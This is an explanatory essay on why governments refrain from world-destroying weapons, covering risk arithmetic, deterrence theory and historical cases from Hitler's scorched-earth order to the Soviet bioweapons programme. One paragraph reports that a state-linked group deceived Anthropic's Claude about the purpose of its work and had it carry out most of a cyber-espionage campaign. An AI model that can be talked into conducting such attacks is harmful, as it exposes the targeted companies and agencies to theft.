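# State restraint, deterrence and the risk of catastrophic misuse

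## What it would mean to destroy the world, and who could do it

State restraint is a government's choice not to use means of mass destruction that it has or could build. The choice may come from self-interest, fear of retaliation or a moral norm. The usual example is nuclear weapons, which no government has detonated in war since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The self-interested explanation is that a government that destroyed the world would destroy itself and everything it governs, so it has no reason to do so. If no government gains from the end of the world, is humanity safe from deliberate catastrophe?

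"The end of the world" can mean outcomes whose death tolls differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and actors besides governments might try to cause one.

### Three levels of harm

The lowest level is a mass-casualty attack, which kills thousands or even millions of people while the rest of the world carries on. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) gives the example of terrorists detonating a nuclear bomb in New York City. The attack would devastate the city but would endanger humanity as a whole only through a long chain of later consequences.

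The next category is civilizational devastation, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. In a population of roughly 8 billion, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people, but an event could meet the economic condition with far fewer deaths. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a danger would justify drastic measures, such as a large increase in surveillance. He thought that even people suspicious of such measures would accept them to prevent something much smaller than the death of everyone.

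Human extinction is the third level. Catastrophic misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, includes the worst mass-casualty attacks and everything above them. Writers define these levels differently. Kallenborn and Ackerman, for instance, use "existential harm" to mean either extinction or a global collapse of civilization, so their conclusions about existential harm do not carry over to an attack that kills ten million people.

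The levels matter because an argument that succeeds at one may fail at another. For example, someone might argue that no engineered disease could kill every human being, because some people live in remote places, some would resist infection and governments would respond. That argument may well be sound about extinction, but it doesn't rule out a disease that kills one person in five. Kallenborn and Ackerman agree that natural barriers and human countermeasures would make it hard for any disease to wipe out the species, but they also have little doubt that terrorists with biological weapons could cause mass casualties.

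The argument from self-interest has the same weakness. It is strongest for extinction, which no government survives. But a government that kills a great many people in another country may survive, and may expect to gain. For example, in 1945 the United States used two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Harm from separate attacks can also add up. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anybody could make a nuclear weapon from household materials. No single bomb would devastate civilization, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. If a bomb instead took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities would probably escape. But if the same work could produce a disease able to kill billions from one release, he expects that civilization would probably last only a few years. The danger depends on both how easy each incident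 is to cause and how much harm it does.

### Means and motives

The technologies at issue are nuclear weapons, engineered disease and advanced AI. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use, and that the United States and Russia owned almost 86 per cent of the total. Biotechnology is more widespread because universities, hospitals and companies use it for good purposes. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that experts disagree about whether anyone outside a government could turn it into a weapon of the most extreme kind. A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and many people use them. AI might be dangerous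 in its own right or because it helps someone with nuclear weapons or engineered disease.

A non-state actor is an individual, group or company that acts without a government's authority. The term covers burglars and supermarket chains, but not police officers on duty. Bostrom notes that, as far as anyone knows, no non-state actor has possessed a nuclear weapon.

Deliberate catastrophe requires an actor with both the motive and the ability. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive but lacked the ability. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, its leader came to believe that the group must set off the apocalypse, and it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that "Motivation is not enough". The leaders of the large nuclear powers have the ability but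 presumably don't want to cause such a catastrophe.

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counts an actor as able to end civilization only if that actor can obtain a weapon and deliver it on the scale required. He notes that designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, but he puts the number of actors able to end civilization with them at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

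The number of people able to destroy civilization matters because few would want to. If one person in a million would do it given the chance, a group of two able people very probably includes nobody willing, while a group of ten million almost certainly includes someone. Bostrom calls the willing few the "apocalyptic residual", and he worries about the point at which some of them become able to act.

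The most numerous actors are not necessarily the most dangerous. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) examines this question for biological attacks, which it treats as a chain of steps that an attacker must complete. In an invented example, a powerful actor has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and a weak actor has a 50 per cent chance. With ten steps, the powerful actor succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and the weak one about 0.1 per cent, so even a hundred weak actors pose less of a threat than one powerful actor. With two steps, the success rates are 81 and 25 per cent, and the hundred weak actors pose a far greater threat. In the paper's model, too, a powerful actor is likely to be responsible if an attack occurs at all, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of necessary steps falls.

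People can destroy something because they want it gone or while pursuing some other aim. Bostrom illustrates the second possibility with the early history of the bomb. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Nine years later, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test and got 15. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the earlier calculation had been the doubtful one. If the project's leaders had known of a 1 per cent chance that a test would end all life, had needed ten more years to settle the matter, and had feared that Hitler would have the bomb before then, they might have gone ahead. They would not have wanted to end the world, and knowing that nobody gains from ending it would not have stopped them.

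In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015) describes existing nuclear arsenals as a device with two adjustable knobs, one for its explosive power and one for the probability that it goes off in any given year. He remarks that it can go off "even if nobody wants it to". Many cases fall between accident and intent. A government that fires first because it expects an attack has used its weapons deliberately, although it may have meant only to save itself.

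### Two ways to deter

Deterrence means discouraging somebody from an action they might otherwise take. In Schaub's (2009) account, the adversary compares the expected value of defiance with that of compliance, and deterrence succeeds if defiance has the lower value. The deterring side can lower that value by increasing the losses the adversary would suffer from defiance or by reducing its benefits.

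Deterrence by punishment takes the first route, preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. Speeding fines work the same way, since the prospect of paying one discourages drivers from speeding without physically stopping them. Between nuclear powers, the threat depends on forces that can survive a surprise attack and strike back (a second-strike capability).

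Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan gives the example of a car owner who fits an anti-theft device and leaves nothing valuable inside, so that a thief looks for an easier target. Swan also lists cameras as a precaution, and these arguably deter by both denial and punishment, because the footage may help the police find the thief afterwards. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study of how to prevent wars of aggression, found that few strategies are purely one or the other.

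Punishment works only if the punisher can find the offender. The offender must also believe the threat and have something they care about losing. Mazarr and colleagues cite the strategist Glenn Snyder's 1959 argument that an attacker can see defences but has to estimate the likely punishment largely by guessing the defender's intentions. Denial can work against someone who is anonymous or indifferent to death, provided the defences hold.

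### How small risks add up

A danger that is unlikely in any one year may be likely over a lifetime. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe in one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60.5 per cent. The 1 per cent is chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate of any real danger. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39.5 per cent over 50 years and about 63 per cent over a century. Adding the yearly chances would give 50 per cent for the first 50 years, which is too high because it counts cases with catastrophes in several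 years more than once.

The letter *n* can also count actors. If each of *n* actors able to cause a catastrophe has a chance *p* of doing so this year, the same expression gives the chance that at least one of them does. Sotos combines the two uses by multiplying the number of actors by the number of years. From this he derives a rule of thumb that a civilization's median survival time, in years, is about 0.7 divided by the product of the number of able actors and the yearly probability for each. His probability covers every reason an actor might set off the catastrophe, including mistakes and badly designed safeguards.

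*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the equation to an engineered plague, assuming that each actor able to cause one has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. If 180,000 people are able to, the median survival time is 3.8 years. The paper also considers the objection that causing such a plague would take money for staff and equipment as well as scientific knowledge. If that limits the number to 2,755 entities, the median rises to 251 years, and with only two it would be nearly 350,000 years.

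These results are only as reliable as their inputs. The figure of 180,000 comes from Sotos, who counted people who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, as a stand-in for those who could exploit some future, as yet undescribed technique. Many of them surely could not. The one in a million is also an assumption. A small number of actors does not guarantee safety either. Two governments that each carried a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent would together produce roughly the 1 per cent in the worked example, as would 180,000 people who each carried a yearly risk of about one in 18 million.

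The formula also assumes independence, meaning that what happens in one year, or what one actor does, doesn't change the chances for other years or actors. This may well be false. Tense years tend to follow one another, with the same leaders and quarrels, and one government's preparations for war can frighten another into preparing too. Bostrom raises the possibility that attacks may inspire imitators, which matters most where it would take many separate attacks to devastate civilization. The probability may also change over time, and Sotos concedes that in a real civilization both the number of able actors and the risk from each are unlikely to stay constant.

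Using an average probability can understate or overstate the risk, depending on why the probabilities vary. Sotos argues that, for a given average, any spread around it makes survival less likely. In the limiting case, one able actor who is certain to act makes the catastrophe certain. This is right when the spread comes from differences between actors, but wrong when it reflects doubt about a single probability that applies every year. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is about 32 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent if the yearly risk were known to be 1 per cent. The chance is lower because there is a 50 per cent probability that there is no risk at all.

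## Why a government has little to gain from destroying the world

Only a few governments could devastate civilization, so the danger from them depends mainly on how likely each one is to try. A short argument suggests that the probability is very low:

1. Rulers want to stay alive and in power.
2. Holding power requires a population to govern, a territory and an economy.
3. Destroying the world would take all three from the attacker as well as from everyone else.
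4. So a ruler who understood the consequences would not destroy the world.

The conclusion follows only if rulers care most about survival and power. Most probably do, but some might care more about revenge, honour or an ideology, and the argument does not apply to them.

The philosopher Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, applies this reasoning to North Korea. Its leaders may dream of ruling the world, and might even decide that firing nuclear missiles at the West would help. But an all-out exchange could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate and harvests fail worldwide. The regime would struggle to control a large territory during a famine. Torres thinks the same holds for most states, provided their leaders are rational.

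A contagious disease could also return to the country that released it. Covid-19 reached almost every country within months, although many governments closed their borders. A government that deliberately released something worse would have to protect its own people first, which would probably mean vaccinating millions without raising suspicion. The disease might then change until the vaccine no longer worked. Anthrax doesn't have this drawback because it hardly ever spreads between people, but for the same reason a single release could not spread around the world.

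Supporters of the argument can add that a government is easy to find and punish because it has a capital, an army and known leaders. This matters mainly for attacks too small to cause human extinction, since extinction would leave nobody to do the punishing. A government might survive a smaller attack and even profit from it if the victims did nothing. The best-known example of deterrence through the threat of retaliation is mutual assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

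They can also point out that a ruler needs help. A leader who is dying, deluded or bent on revenge might give the order anyway, but other people have to pass it on and carry it out, and any of them might refuse. If ten people in turn had to obey, each with a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the order would get through only about 35 per cent of the time, like the ten-step attack in Sandberg and Nelson's example. However, this assumes that each person decides independently and that nobody can replace those who refuse. If the ruler shoots the first person to refuse, the next is more likely to obey. The number of people needed also depends on the weapon, since launching missiles takes far fewer than demolishing a country's factories and bridges by hand.

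### Destruction and domination

The argument applies only to destroying the world. Governments do expect to gain from conquest, repression, genocide and espionage, and the argument's first two premises help to explain why. A ruler who wants to keep power, and needs people, land and wealth to do so, has a reason to seize more of all three and to control the people more tightly. Genocide can also look like a gain to the people who order it. The Nazi government murdered about six million Jews in the belief that Germany would be stronger without them. A government can kill on that catastrophic scale without endangering its own survival in the way that a world-destroying weapon would.

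In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, separates the risks of misuse by the size of the actor. He associates small actors mainly with biological and cyber weapons, and worries that large actors might use AI to establish totalitarian rule over the whole world. He recommends strict export controls on the hardware that advanced AI requires and legal limits on AI-powered surveillance. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Amodei also warns that people are about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Export controls would hold back some of Anthropic's foreign competitors, so Amodei has a commercial interest in them. But the distinction between a state destroying the world and a state dominating it doesn't depend on the remedies he recommends.

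Domination may be catastrophic even if the ruler wants everybody to live. Torres defines an existential risk as one that would cause human extinction or permanently compromise humanity's potential for advancement. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would arguably meet the second part of that definition. The ruler would have no selfish reason to avoid this kind of catastrophe, because he would benefit most from it.

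States already use AI for more ordinary purposes. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what turned out to be a spying operation, which it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group deceived Anthropic's model, Claude, about the purpose of the work and used it against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently. These figures and the attribution to China come from Anthropic's own investigation, so SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’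 campaign using Claude* (2025) calls the state sponsorship "alleged".

If Anthropic is right about who was responsible, the motive is easy to understand. A government that steals secrets from foreign companies and agencies wants them to keep producing secrets. The campaign also bears on the claim that rulers need many willing helpers. If software carries out most of a state operation, fewer people can object to it. That makes little difference to espionage, which intelligence officers rarely refuse, but it could matter if a government automated the work of soldiers or police officers ordered to fire on a crowd.

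### Rulers who accepted ruin

By March 1945 Germany had plainly lost the war. On 18 March Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, sent him a memorandum predicting that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks and arguing that the leadership must preserve what the population would need afterwards. According to a letter Speer sent him eleven days later, Hitler replied that if the war was lost the nation would be lost too, and that it was better to destroy even the things people would need for a primitive existence. He said that the Germans had proved the weaker nation, that the future belonged to the "stronger eastern nation", and that the good Germans were already dead.

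*Hitler's Order of March 19, 1945* commanded the destruction of all transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy might use. Hitler's stated reason was to weaken the Allied advance, and he claimed that the enemy would leave only scorched earth behind anyway. The evidence that he also thought the Germans unworthy of survival comes largely from Speer. According to CASSIS's *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's "Nero Order" of 19 March 1945* (2025), the historian Ulrich Schlie similarly attributes the order partly to Hitler's habit of equating his own fate with that of the German people. A ruler who thinks this way wants to keep power until he knows he can't, but once he expects to lose his country, he has no reason to preserve it.

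Speer described the plans and his resistance to them at his trial in Nuremberg (Harvard Law School Library, *Transcript for IMT*, 1946). The regional party leaders were to destroy factories, waterworks, gasworks and stores of food and clothing, while the army blew up bridges, railways and ships. A separate decree from Martin Bormann, the head of the party's central office, ordered millions of people to walk to the centre of the country, with no provision for feeding them. Speer expected a famine. He testified that he ordered explosives in the Ruhr to be dropped down mine shafts, gave the most important plants weapons to fend off demolition parties, and told local army commanders that their orders made no sense. An official in Bormann's office held up the evacuation orders. Hitler had just had eight officers shot for failing to destroy a bridge and announced the executions as a warning.

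The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* recounts that by the end of March Speer had persuaded Hitler to give him sole authority over how to implement the order, although Hitler realized that Speer would almost certainly obstruct it. Officials never carried it out as Hitler had intended.

Speer had good reason to exaggerate his part, since he was on trial for his life, and The Past's *How Albert Speer fooled the world* says he built a "pyramid of untruths" about his career. *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (Schwendemann, 2003) examines another memorandum, written on the same day as his plea for the population. That memorandum does not fit easily with the picture of a man concerned only with life after the war. Still, the International Military Tribunal, which sentenced him to twenty years, accepted that he had sabotaged the demolitions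 at "considerable personal risk". It also found that Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands, had largely prevented the army from carrying out a scorched-earth policy there. So the obstruction probably happened, and Speer wasn't the only one responsible.

It's less clear that officials would have obstructed a stronger ruler. The historian Ian Kershaw, quoted by the museum, saw the failure to carry out the order as the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was waning. Speer testified that after January 1945 officials could carry out any reasonable measure against official policy. When Hitler's authority was intact, the same government had found enough people to carry out the murder of millions. The demolitions also required weeks of work by many people, which gave Speer time to drive around the country and argue against them.

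On 9 August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, the six members of Japan's Supreme War Council split evenly over surrender. Foreign Minister Togo Shigenori and two others wanted to accept the Allied terms provided that the emperor kept his position. The army minister, Anami Korechika, and the two chiefs of staff insisted that Japan also disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and face at most a limited occupation. They did not expect to defeat the United States. They hoped that an invasion would kill so many Americans that Washington would offer better terms, and they were willing to let Japanese people die for this. Onishi Takijiro, the navy's vice chief of staff, spoke of sacrificing 20 million people in suicide attacks, more than a quarter of the home islands' population.

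During the meeting, the council learned of the second atomic bomb, on Nagasaki, but its members remained evenly split. The prime minister, Suzuki Kantaro, then took the highly unusual step of asking Emperor Hirohito to decide, and the emperor chose surrender. He had to repeat the choice on 14 August, after the Allies replied. That night a group of officers murdered the commander of the Imperial Guards division, occupied the palace and searched for the recording of the surrender speech to stop its broadcast. They didn't find it, and senior commanders refused to join them. Anami, who had accepted the emperor's decision but had not informed on the plotters, killed himself.

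Anami and his allies wanted to save the throne and the army, and a self-interested government may want the same. But they would have given up much of the population to do it. This is a difficulty for the argument, because a ruler needs people to govern but doesn't need all of them.

In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, Fidel Castro expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He never had the means to destroy the world himself, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did. In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, dated 26 October, Castro told Khrushchev that the Soviet Union must never let the Americans strike first with nuclear weapons. If they invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". He thought an air raid was more likely, but that wouldn't meet his condition. The Soviet archive's version,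 *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), is slightly milder. In it, Castro writes that the moment would be right for "considering" such a step.

Khrushchev took this as a proposal to strike first. In his reply of 30 October, in Khrushchev and Castro's *Cuban Missile Crisis* letters (1962), he made the self-interest argument as a ruler who had nuclear weapons. He wrote that the strike would start a thermonuclear world war in which the Soviet Union would suffer greatly and Cuba would burn first. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he wrote, but to lose as little as possible and win later. He had already agreed to withdraw the missiles and was trying to placate an angry ally, so the letter is partly a justification after the fact, though it is consistent with what he did.

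In *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*, Alekseev (1962) reported Castro's complaint that Khrushchev had misunderstood him. Castro said he had meant a strike only if Cuba were attacked, with Soviet people dying alongside Cubans. Alekseev replied that Moscow had understood the condition, but that even then it could hardly use nuclear arms without looking for other means.

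Thirty years later, Castro still held essentially the same view. At a conference in Havana in 1992, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the crisis, asked him whether he would have recommended using the nuclear weapons on the island. According to McNamara's account in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), Castro said he would have agreed to their use, although he believed that Cuba would "disappear". The Los Angeles Times (1992) noted that there was no sign Castro could have ordered their use, because the decision on the short-range weapons lay with the Soviet commander, Issa Pliyev.

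Castro told McNamara that he had assumed an invasion would lead to nuclear war. If he was right, holding back would have saved nothing. The argument that self-interest restrains rulers therefore has a gap, because a ruler who is neither mad nor fanatical can misjudge the other side and conclude that restraint will leave him nothing to keep.

In Moscow in November 1957, Mao Zedong made perhaps the most alarming remarks about nuclear war by any head of a large state. He told communist leaders from other countries that such a war might kill a third of the world's population of about 2.7 billion, or perhaps half. The other half would survive, he said, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and the population would recover after some years. Even a third is more than twice the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation.

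China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, and Mao had a reason to sound unafraid of a country that did, because a government is harder to intimidate if its enemies believe it can absorb a nuclear attack. He acted much more cautiously than he spoke. When his forces shelled the Nationalist-held island of Quemoy in 1958, he ordered them not to fire on American ships, and in 1969 China's leaders left Beijing because they feared a Soviet attack. After its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept a small arsenal for decades. The speech still deserves some weight, because Mao gave a selfish and ideological reason for accepting a war that might kill over a billion people, which was that his side would inherit what remained.

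### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the hardest case for the argument, because a government with much to lose spent two decades preparing weapons that could have spread back to its own people.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It was one of the three governments that received other countries' ratifications. It then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, who had been its first deputy director before he moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme had around 60,000 people at its height.

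The Soviet biological weapons program included work on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person. Smallpox was a particularly reckless choice. The World Health Organization declared in 1980 that the disease no longer existed in nature, after a campaign that the Soviet Union had proposed and supplied with vaccine. As countries stopped vaccinating, a growing share of the world's population, including Soviet citizens, had no immunity.

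To protect their own side, the Soviet planners seem to have relied on distance, medicine and the state's power to quarantine its citizens. The military archives remain closed, so historians depend heavily on former insiders such as Alibek, whose testimony is hard to check and who had some interest in making the programme sound formidable. In his account, the contagious agents were meant for distant targets, above all the United States, in an all-out war, while the armed forces would use less contagious diseases closer to their own troops. A parallel secret programme worked on vaccines and treatments for the Soviet population.

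None of these was dependable, and the Soviet Union had evidence of this at home. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, and smallpox would have been much harder to contain. An outbreak of smallpox in the Soviet town of Aralsk in 1971 may have begun with an open-air weapons test, although experts dispute this.

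The Soviet programme also casts doubt on the further claims that a government is easy to find and punish and that its officials would refuse to take part. Western governments didn't learn the programme's scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, and very few of them told anyone outside. Many knew only their own part of it. Others believed, as Alibek says he did, that the United States was still building such weapons after renouncing them in 1969, and that their own work was helping to defend their country.

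This was also not a deterrent in any normal sense, because an enemy can't be frightened of a weapon he doesn't know about. The military most likely wanted the contagious agents for a war in which nuclear weapons were already destroying Soviet cities. If so, self-interest explains why nobody used the agents in peacetime, but also why somebody might have used them in that war, when there would have been little left to protect.

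### How much the cases can prove

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that none of these rulers tried to end humanity. Hitler wanted to ruin Germany but expected the future to belong to another nation. Anami wanted better terms, Castro wanted to defeat an invasion, and Mao imagined a socialist world with well over a billion people in it. The Soviet planners expected their country to survive somehow. When a ruler or faction did want something terrible, somebody else usually stood in the way. Speer and others obstructed the demolitions, Hirohito overruled half of his war council, and Khrushchev rejected Castro's advice. Nobody stopped the Soviet programme while it was growing, but its leaders never used what it produced in war.

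However, most of these people could not have ended the world. Hitler, Anami and Castro never controlled a nuclear weapon, and Mao had none when he made his speech. Of those discussed here, only the Soviet rulers had anything close to the means to do so at the time. The cases therefore show how people behave when they are ready to sacrifice a nation, but not what the same people would have done with a large nuclear arsenal and subordinates who obeyed within minutes.

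The record of rulers who did have such arsenals is better evidence, but it is limited. If the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have been able to devastate civilization since about 1960, then by the end of 2025 there had been two such leaders for 66 years, or 132 leader-years, and none had deliberately done it. If the chance of a leader doing so were an independent 1 per cent each year, the probability of no such attack in that period would be 27 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be 88 per cent. The record therefore makes the lower figure more plausible than the higher one, but it can't rule out a risk that would be intolerable over a century.

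## How fear of retaliation came to restrain the nuclear powers

The usual explanation for the restraint of American and Soviet leaders is that each side feared the other's retaliation. American strategists developed this idea between 1946 and the early 1970s, largely by finding situations in which the existing version would fail.

### Preventing wars instead of winning them

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, called the bomb "a weapon for aggressors" because surprise and terror were intrinsic to it. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the political scientist Bernard Brodie (1946) replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no reason to fear retaliation. A government that destroyed its enemy's cities would gain little if it lost its own a few hours or days later. Brodie wrote that the American military establishment had until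 then existed chiefly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

He didn't think the bomb would keep the peace by itself. If a country could use it without fear of substantial retaliation, he expected it to encourage aggression, so the first task of American policy was to make sure the United States could strike back after an attack. The aggressor did not have to be certain of retaliation. It was enough to believe there was a good chance of it, even mistakenly. It would also matter relatively little which side had more bombs, since both would suffer incalculable destruction.

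Brodie conceded that irresponsible or desperate men might again rule powerful states. He hoped that the prospect of retaliation would at least persuade their military supporters that aggression would bring serious losses on their own side. Because there were only two or three great powers, he thought it inconceivable that the victim would not know who had attacked. That assumption holds much better for missiles than for a disease.

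### Massive retaliation

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, but for several years the United States had far more bombs. The Soviet army, however, was larger than any force the United States and its allies could put into Europe, and President Eisenhower feared that matching it would ruin the American economy. On 12 January 1954 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the country would rely on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". Commentators named the policy massive retaliation. It implied that even a limited communist attack might bring a nuclear response against the Soviet Union or China.

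It was doubtful whether anyone would believe this threat of retaliation. In May 1954 Vietnamese communists defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu, and the United States did not retaliate. The threat became harder to believe as Soviet forces acquired the means to reach American cities, because carrying it out over a small war would then have been close to suicidal.

A defender of massive retaliation could use Brodie's point that a threat can deter without being certain. An aggressor who hopes to seize one province may decide that even a 1 per cent chance of losing his capital is too high. But he may also treat 1 per cent as zero and attack, and the other side must then choose between nuclear war and giving in. The Kennedy administration built up conventional forces to give itself other choices, and NATO formally adopted this approach, called flexible response, in 1967.

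### Why having the bomb was not enough

Even a believable threat to retaliate fails if the enemy can destroy the weapons first. Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that most Western commentators had overlooked this. He was an analyst at RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The journal *Foreign Affairs* published a version of the paper in January 1959, and The Defense Post (2024) describes it as an instant sensation.

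Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere. Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. He had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate places in very strong shelters, each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack.

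What mattered, he concluded, was second-strike capability, or the ability to "strike second", as he put it. He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force had to clear:

1. It must operate safely and affordably for years of peace.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Somebody must decide to retaliate and get the order to the forces.
4. The bombers or missiles must be able to reach enemy territory.
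5. They must get past the enemy's air defences.
6. They must destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A force that can overcome only five of the six obstacles to retaliation does not deter an attack. Congressional hearings in 1956, for instance, put American bombers' average flying time at 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, and some of the aircraft in the air carried no bombs. Yet many people believed that a third of the bombers were always airborne and so safe from a surprise attack. Building more bases wasn't a good solution. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting equipment cost around half a billion dollars over five years, whereas one Soviet missile that might destroy it on the ground cost about 16 million.

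He also disputed the claim that no sane government would start a nuclear war. More than 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and the country had recovered. Striking first could seem less risky to Soviet leaders if they thought that a surprise attack would keep their losses well below that number, and that waiting might lead to a disastrous defeat or an American attack.

Wohlstetter overestimated the immediate danger. By September 1961 American intelligence had reduced its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far too few for the attack he feared. His reasoning about what a deterrent requires did not depend on his forecast of the danger.

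### The condition for deterrence

The reasoning comes down to a comparison. Let *G* be what an attacker would gain from a successful attack, compared with leaving things as they are. Let *p* be the chance that the victim retaliates effectively and *L* the loss that retaliation would cause. The threat deters a rational attacker when

*G* < *p* × *L*

The probability of retaliation, *p*, combines the chance that enough weapons survive an attack and work with the chance that the victim's government then decides to use them. Critics of massive retaliation doubted that a government would carry out the threat, while Wohlstetter doubted that enough weapons would survive.

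Suppose an attacker would gain 100 units from a successful attack and lose 1,000 if the defender retaliated. The units are arbitrary, since nobody can measure such gains and losses precisely. The defender keeps all its bombers at a few known airfields, and a surprise attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying every one. If any survive, there is an 80 per cent chance that the defender will use them. The chance of retaliation is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent, and the expected loss is 40 units, which is less than the attacker can expect to gain.

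If the defender instead puts its weapons in ten submarines, and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of sinking each one before it can fire, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. At least one therefore survives about 89 per cent of the time. If the chance that the defender uses its surviving weapons is still 80 per cent, the chance of retaliation is about 71 per cent and the expected loss is about 714. The attack is now a very bad choice, although retaliation would do the same damage as before.

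To get the same deterrent effect from the airfields, the defender would have to make retaliation almost eighteen times as destructive. This is why hiding or protecting weapons usually deters more effectively than adding to them.

The submarine calculation assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently. If one new technique could reveal all ten submarines at once, a fleet of ten would be hardly safer than a single submarine, which is why some strategists worry that AI could help to find them. The condition also assumes that the attacker cares about the loss. For a ruler such as Hitler in March 1945, who had stopped valuing his country's survival, *L* may be close to zero.

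### Submarines and silos

The United States quickly built forces that could survive a nuclear attack. The submarine *George Washington* began the first patrol with Polaris missiles in November 1960, and the Air Force put the first Minuteman missiles on alert in underground silos in October 1962. Minuteman used solid fuel, so crews could keep it ready to launch for long periods. The silos protected the missiles, and an attacker had to land a warhead close to each one to destroy it.

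Wohlstetter saw promise in both missile silos and submarines but warned against relying on either alone. He thought submarines were good at surviving an attack, but that the order to fire might not reach them because the enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres. The United States kept its bombers as well as its silos and submarines, partly so that no single weakness would disable all three.

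According to Robert McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 41 submarines with 656 missile launchers, and about 600 long-range bombers by September 1967. Most of the submarine launchers were at sea at any time, and the Air Force kept about 40 per cent of the bombers on high alert.

### How much destruction was enough

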